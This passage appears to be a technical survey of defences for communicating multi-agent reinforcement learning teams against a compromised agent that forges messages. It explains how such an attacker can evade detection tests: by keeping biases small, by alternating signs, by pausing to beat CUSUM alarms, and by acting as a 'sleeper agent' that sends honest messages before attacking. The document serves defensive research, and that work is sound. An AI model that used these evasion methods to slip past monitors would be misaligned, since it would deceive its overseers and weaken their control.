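| Bias added to each message | Rounds to detect it | Average shift of the median per round | Total shift by then, if shifts add up |
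|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3σ | 250 | 0.06σ | 15σ |
| 0.5σ | 90 | 0.10σ | 9σ |
| 1.0σ | 23 | 0.18σ | 4σ |
| 1.5σ | 10 | 0.24σ | 2.4σ |

If errors accumulate over rounds, a patient attacker does more harm before detection with a small bias than with a large one. A small bias does little harm when errors don't carry over from one round to the next. For example, when robots must come within 1 m of a dock, a bias of 0.3σ raises the failure rate only from 6.2% to 6.4%.

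Real receivers need more rounds than the table shows. A receiver that doesn't know the honest mean could use the average of the other four messages instead, but the noise in that average raises the number of rounds needed by a quarter, to 13 for a bias of 1.5σ and 312 for 0.3σ. If the receiver repeats the 10-round test 100 times during a mission, an honest sender also has about a 10% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

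Correlated errors lengthen the delay because each new message adds less information. If the correlation between errors in consecutive rounds is ρ, and it is multiplied by ρ with each additional round between them, the receiver needs about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times as many rounds. At ρ = 0.8 the factor is 9, so the receiver needs about 90 rounds instead of 10, or 2,240 instead of 250.

If the honest spread comes entirely from fixed calibration errors, averaging each robot's messages over a longer time doesn't help the receiver detect a compromised sender. About 13% of honest robots are permanently more than 1.5σ off, so their averages look like a compromised sender's. The receiver could instead look for a change from each robot's usual error, but a robot compromised from the start has no honest record to compare with.

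### Attackers that alternate or pause

An attacker can evade a test on the average by sending values 1.5σ too high in one round and 1.5σ too low in the next. The errors then cancel over time, so evading the test this way prevents the attacker from doing harm that depends on accumulated error. But if errors don't carry over between rounds, alternating does as much harm as a constant offset, and the robots still miss their dock in 13.5% of rounds.

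The receiver could average the squared deviations, which don't cancel when the attacker alternates signs. They average σ² for an honest sender and 2.25σ² for this attacker. At the same false-alarm rate, the receiver can detect the difference after 21 rounds. An attacker who alternates between +1σ and −1σ passes this check too, because its squared deviations average σ², the same as an honest sender's.

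An attacker can also avoid detection by pausing the bias. Many monitoring systems use CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up evidence of a change, resets to zero whenever the total would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. To detect a bias of b standard deviations, the receiver adds b·y − b²/2 for each deviation y. On average, a biased message raises the total by b²/2 and an honest one lowers it by the same amount, so an attacker who biases fewer than half of its messages can keep the total from growing steadily.

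*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes this on-and-off attack on power networks. The attack works especially well when operators tolerate few false alarms, because they then have to set a high threshold. Standen and colleagues likewise say that how detectable an attack is depends partly on its timing, its size and the number of altered messages.

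An attacker may also behave honestly for a long time before sending biased messages. After 1,000 honest rounds, ten messages with a bias of 1.5σ move the sender's lifetime average by only 0.015σ. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), a paper on networked control systems, calls such a participant a "sleeper agent" and proposes testing only a moving window of recent observations. A short window reacts quickly but misses small biases. A window of 10 rounds suits a bias of 1.5σ, but a bias of 0.3σ needs a window of 250 rounds.

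### A learned filter, and an attacker that learns too

These tests require someone to specify what honest messages look like. Xue and colleagues instead train a filter from examples. One neural network, the detector, estimates the probability that each message needs repair. A second network, the reconstructor, replaces each flagged message with an estimate of what the sender would have sent if it were honest. Training uses both the team's reward and labels that mark which messages are malicious. The reconstructor also trains on honest messages, so that it learns to leave them unchanged when the detector flags them by mistake.

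The filter was tested on three agents hunting six prey on a 7 × 7 grid. One compromised agent learned to send harmful messages and was penalized for straying far from its original ones. Its messages cut the team's return by 40% in one version of the game and by 33% in another, where the team lost points for failed catches. With the filter, the return recovered to near its normal level.

Then they froze the filter and let the attacker continue learning. The return fell again, by about 30% and 20%. A filter trained against one attack learns the patterns of that attack, which the attacker can then change.

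So they also trained the filter against an adapting attacker in a zero-sum game, where the team loses whatever the attacker gains. The training keeps a collection of attacks and a collection of filters and repeats four steps.

1. Play every attack against every filter and record the average returns.
2. Find a mixture of attacks and a mixture of filters such that neither side could do better by switching (a Nash equilibrium).
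3. Train a new attack against the mixture of filters, and a new filter against the mixture of attacks.
4. Add both to the collections.

In the four hunting and StarCraft tests with one attacker, the resulting mixture of filters scored 2% to 11% higher than a filter trained in the ordinary way. This is a modest gain for a method that has to train many attackers and filters.

A forged message within the honest spread would be harder for this filter to handle. The detector has little to find in a message that looks ordinary, whereas the attacked messages in the example that Xue and colleagues illustrate differed clearly from the originals. The reconstructor also works from the flagged message alone. If the attacker adds a small change to a real message, most of the real content is still there to recover, but a message set to the honest mean plus zσ contains nothing about what the compromised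 agent saw. Yu and colleagues similarly object that a receiver cannot restore useful messages once an attacker has replaced them, because those messages contained information the receiver lacks.

The filter can also damage honest messages. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) added it to a StarCraft team that was not under attack. The win rate fell from 81.2% to 80.9%, which they attribute to wrong corrections.

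### Deciding from small subsets of messages

A receiver can also limit the effect of forged messages without identifying them. Sun and colleagues propose a defence, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), that does this by computing a suggested action from each of many small groups of messages.

1. During training, the agent acts on its own observations and k randomly chosen messages, never on all of them at once.
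2. In use, it forms every possible group of k messages from those it received.
3. It runs its policy once for each group, which gives one suggested action per group.
4. If the actions come from a list, it takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, such as a speed, it takes the median of each component.

Suppose two of 9 agents are compromised and AME uses groups of k = 2 messages. The receiver gets 8 messages, which form 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs. Six of the messages are honest, and they form 6 × 5/2 = 15 purely honest pairs. For continuous actions, AME requires more than half of the groups to be purely honest, so 15 is just enough. With k = 3, only 20 of the 56 groups are purely honest, and the guarantee fails. With three compromised senders and k = 2, only 10 of the 28 pairs are purely honest, so the receiver would have to use one message at a time to keep the guarantee.

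When agents choose actions from a list, the winner needs more than 13 votes, since the attacker might influence all 13 contaminated pairs. If all 15 honest pairs agree, their action wins. If they split 12 to 3, the attacker could add 13 votes to the three and overturn the honest majority. The threshold guarantees only that at least one honest pair supports any action that gets more than 13 votes.

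Sun and colleagues tested AME in a game where 9 agents collect food and a simulation where 10 distributors manage stock for 300 buyers. The attackers sent random messages, rearranged or reversed real ones, or learned which messages hurt a chosen victim most. With k = 2, agents using AME earned about as much reward with one or two compromised senders as with none. The guarantee no longer holds with three compromised senders, but these agents still did better than undefended ones. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages.

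Even a version of AME that used one random pair of messages per decision did much better than no defence. A random pair contains no forged messages 54% of the time, so part of AME's protection may come from relying on fewer messages.

### Why the guarantee leaves room for in-spread messages

For continuous actions, AME guarantees that each component of the action lies within the range that honest groups could have suggested. The reasoning is the same as for a median. More than half of the suggestions come from honest groups, so the middle one cannot lie beyond all the honest ones, however extreme the others are. But an in-spread attacker needs only to move the action from one part of that range to another.

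Suppose six honest robots send 8.7, 9.4, 9.8, 10.2, 10.6 and 11.3 m, and the receiver's policy, given any two messages, is to drive to their average. Pairs of honest messages give positions from 9.05 to 10.95 m. The table shows where the receiver goes when the two remaining robots send the same value.

| Both remaining robots send | Average of all eight | Median of all eight | AME with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
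| 10.0 m | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 11.2 m | 10.3 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 m | 257.5 | 10.4 | 10.9 |

AME prevents the failure in the last row, though a median does so better with this policy. Against the forgeries of 11.2 m, AME's output moves as far as a plain average. A trained policy could work better than averaging, so these numbers illustrate the guarantee but are not a forecast of AME's performance.

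Sun and colleagues argue that the range is often safe. If honest messages suggest driving at 40 or 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably safe too. They also acknowledge that the range can contain dangerous actions, and they bound the reward the team might lose:

loss ≤ (ε_R + γ·V·ε_P)/(1 − γ).

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the range, ε_P measures how differently those actions can affect what happens next, and V is the largest possible return in absolute value. If honest readings disagree enough that one action in the range reaches the dock and another misses it, ε_R is 1. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then at least 100 points, the most the team could earn. The guarantee is strong when honest agents nearly agree, which is also when an attacker who stays within their spread can change its message only a little.

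AME has to run the policy 28 times per decision with 9 agents and 36 times with 10. A more serious problem arises when only one teammate knows something important. If one of eight teammates has seen the receiver's food, its message appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 pairs can outvote those 7. Yu and colleagues found that AME performed poorly even without an attack for this reason. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, AME slightly improved normal performance, raising the StarCraft win rate from 81.2% to 82.2%. AME's effect on normal performance evidently depends on how much the agents' information overlaps.

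### Comparing relayed copies

If an attacker alters messages in transit, the receiver can check them against copies that took a different route. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Panagou use this idea to protect the parameters that agents exchange during training for the networks that estimate future and team rewards.

Agents exchange parameters in two rounds. Each agent first sends its parameters to its neighbours, and each neighbour then forwards what it received. The receiver gets several copies of the same parameters and accepts them only if enough copies match exactly. If three separate routes connect two agents and the attacker can alter at most one transmission per exchange, at least two of the three copies arrive unaltered. A receiver that requires two matching copies therefore always gets the real parameters, however small the alteration was.

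Unlike a trimmed mean, this leaves no bias from small alterations. It also avoids an imbalance that trimming creates. When agents trim, each discards different values, so one agent may use a neighbour's parameters while that neighbour ignores the agent's own. This biases what the team learns, even apart from the forgeries.

Lee and Panagou prove that when the agents' reward estimates are linear in the parameters, they converge to the same values as they would without an attack. They also tested neural networks on a task in which ten agents form a circle around a landmark. With one or two altered transmissions per exchange, the team matched the reward of an unattacked team, while a trimmed mean and another robust method ended with lower rewards.

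But relaying works only if every agent is honest. If a compromised robot sends 11.2 to everyone, the relayed copies will all match. Relaying can reveal only that a message changed on the way or that a sender sent different messages to different teammates. Lee and Panagou accept the restriction to honest agents because an exact guarantee is generally impossible when agents may lie. Sun and colleagues point out that encryption has the same limitation, since an attacker who has taken over an agent can change its messages before they are sent.

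The method protects parameters during training, and its effect on messages that guide the next action has not been shown. The same comparison should work on such messages, since it requires only exact copies, but each decision would have to wait for the second round. The second round also adds traffic. The smallest network of the kind the method uses, with ten agents and protection against one alteration, has three hubs connected to everyone and seven agents connected only to the hubs. The agents send 48 messages in the first round and forward 306 in the second.

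### Reducing the room and the weight of a forgery

Without outside knowledge, no aggregator can remove the shift caused by a single round of such messages, but a designer can reduce it by narrowing the spread of honest messages.

Reducing σ can greatly lower the failure rate when the tolerance is fixed. With one sender 1.5σ too high, halving σ to 0.5 m cuts the robots' failure rate from 13.5% to about 0.01%. The attacker can then do more harm with a larger forgery, but even an extreme one causes only 0.31% of rounds to fail.

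Each robot could halve its error by averaging four independent readings before sending a message. This takes time, during which a fast target may move away, and it does not remove fixed differences between robots. Designers could also train agents to send more similar messages, but the messages might then lose the differences that made them useful.

Adding senders limits a forger's effect if the attacker cannot compromise the new ones too. Going from five senders to nine halves how far one forger can shift the median. If all the robots run the same flawed software, the extra ones may only give the attacker more forgers, and two forgers among nine senders can shift the median slightly more than one among five. If every robot sends messages to every other, going from five robots to nine also raises the number of messages per step from 20 to 72.

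ADMAC, a system by Yu and colleagues, uses the receiver's own observations to decide how much each message should count. The receiver first scores every action based on what it has seen. Each message then separately raises or lowers those scores, and its effect is multiplied by a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A separate network estimates that weight from the message and the receiver's own observations and memory. For example, the weight should be low if a message reports a target at a spot the receiver has already searched.

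Suppose an agent's own observations give "left" a score of 1 and "right" a score of 0, and a message adds 2 to the score for "right". If the message has full weight, the agent goes right with 73% probability. If the message has a weight of 0.2, the probability falls to 35%.

The weights come from labelled examples. Yu and colleagues mix honest messages with random and calculated forgeries, then label a message reliable if it favours the action the agent would most likely have taken without an attack. In three tasks with five agents each, ADMAC performed best overall among the methods they compared, including AME. An idealised version that always classified messages correctly did better still, so the estimator's mistakes caused part of the remaining loss.

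Yu and colleagues tested attacks that could change messages without limit, which gives the estimator more to detect than an in-spread attack would. If a robot measures the meeting point itself with the same error σ as its teammates, its reading typically differs from an honest message by √2σ, or about 1.4σ, so a forgery 1.5σ from the truth barely stands out. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens when messages carry unique information, because the receiver then has nothing to check them against.

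### Training the team under attack

In adversarial training, agents learn to cope with an attacker by training against one. The results for communicating teams conflict. Sun and colleagues found that agents trained against two learned attackers were no more robust than ordinary agents. Yu and colleagues found that adversarial training helped against strong attacks but slightly worsened performance when there was no attack.

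DMAC, a 2025 training method by Ma and colleagues, uses an attacker that blocks communication channels instead of forging messages. The attacker learns to choose the few channels whose loss hurts the team most, so the team has to find other ways to share information. In T2MAC, an existing communication method, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication before this training.

The table shows the share of runs in which teams using T2MAC completed their task. In the last four columns, the attacker learned which messages would do the most harm.

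| Task | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, AME | Attack, Xue and colleagues' filter | Attack, DMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battle | 81.2% | 27.8% | 37.6% | 33.2% | 60.4% |
| Navigation | 87.4% | 30.1% | 42.4% | 39.8% | 62.7% |
| Traffic junction | 91.7% | 45.8% | 50.8% | 47.4% | 70.4% |
| Predators and prey | 88.6% | 37.9% | 40.5% | 38.2% | 66.3% |

DMAC recovered more than half of the loss in every task and raised the success rate by about two percentage points when there was no attack. AME did far worse here than in Sun and colleagues' tests, possibly because T2MAC agents choose whom to talk to, so a receiver may get too few messages for honest groups to form a majority.

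DMAC added little communication. Average channel use stayed almost the same in the StarCraft battle and rose by 9% in the predator-prey game. But DMAC needs an additional round of training, which designers would probably have to repeat whenever the team or the task changed.

The attacks in these tests did not have to stay within the spread of honest messages. Random messages were almost as damaging as learned ones, reducing the StarCraft win rate to 32.1%, compared with 27.8% for learned messages. This suggests that much of the damage came from messages unlike anything the team normally sends. Training with blocked channels should still help somewhat against forgeries within the honest spread, because an agent that relies less on each teammate is less affected when one teammate's message is slightly wrong. However, it doesn't teach the agent to recognise a plausible but false message. No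 published work seems to have trained a communicating team against forgeries restricted to the honest spread, which would be the most direct way to test whether training can protect against them.

### When the unusual message is true

Most of these defences give less influence to a message that differs from the others, even if it is a true warning from the only car that can see another vehicle coming. How sceptical a receiver should be depends on how much harm would result from trusting a false message and from discounting a true one.

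In Xue and colleagues' version of the junction game, the penalty for a collision is 10 points. At each time step, a car also loses 0.01 points multiplied by the number of steps since it set out, so one extra stop on a 20-step journey adds a penalty of about 0.2 points. If ignoring a true warning causes a collision, and obeying any warning means one extra stop, the car should obey whenever the warning has more than a 2% chance of being true. A filter that discarded every warning more likely to be forged than honest would therefore cause far more harm than it prevented. But an attacker can exploit this low threshold by sending false warnings that delay the team a little at every junction.
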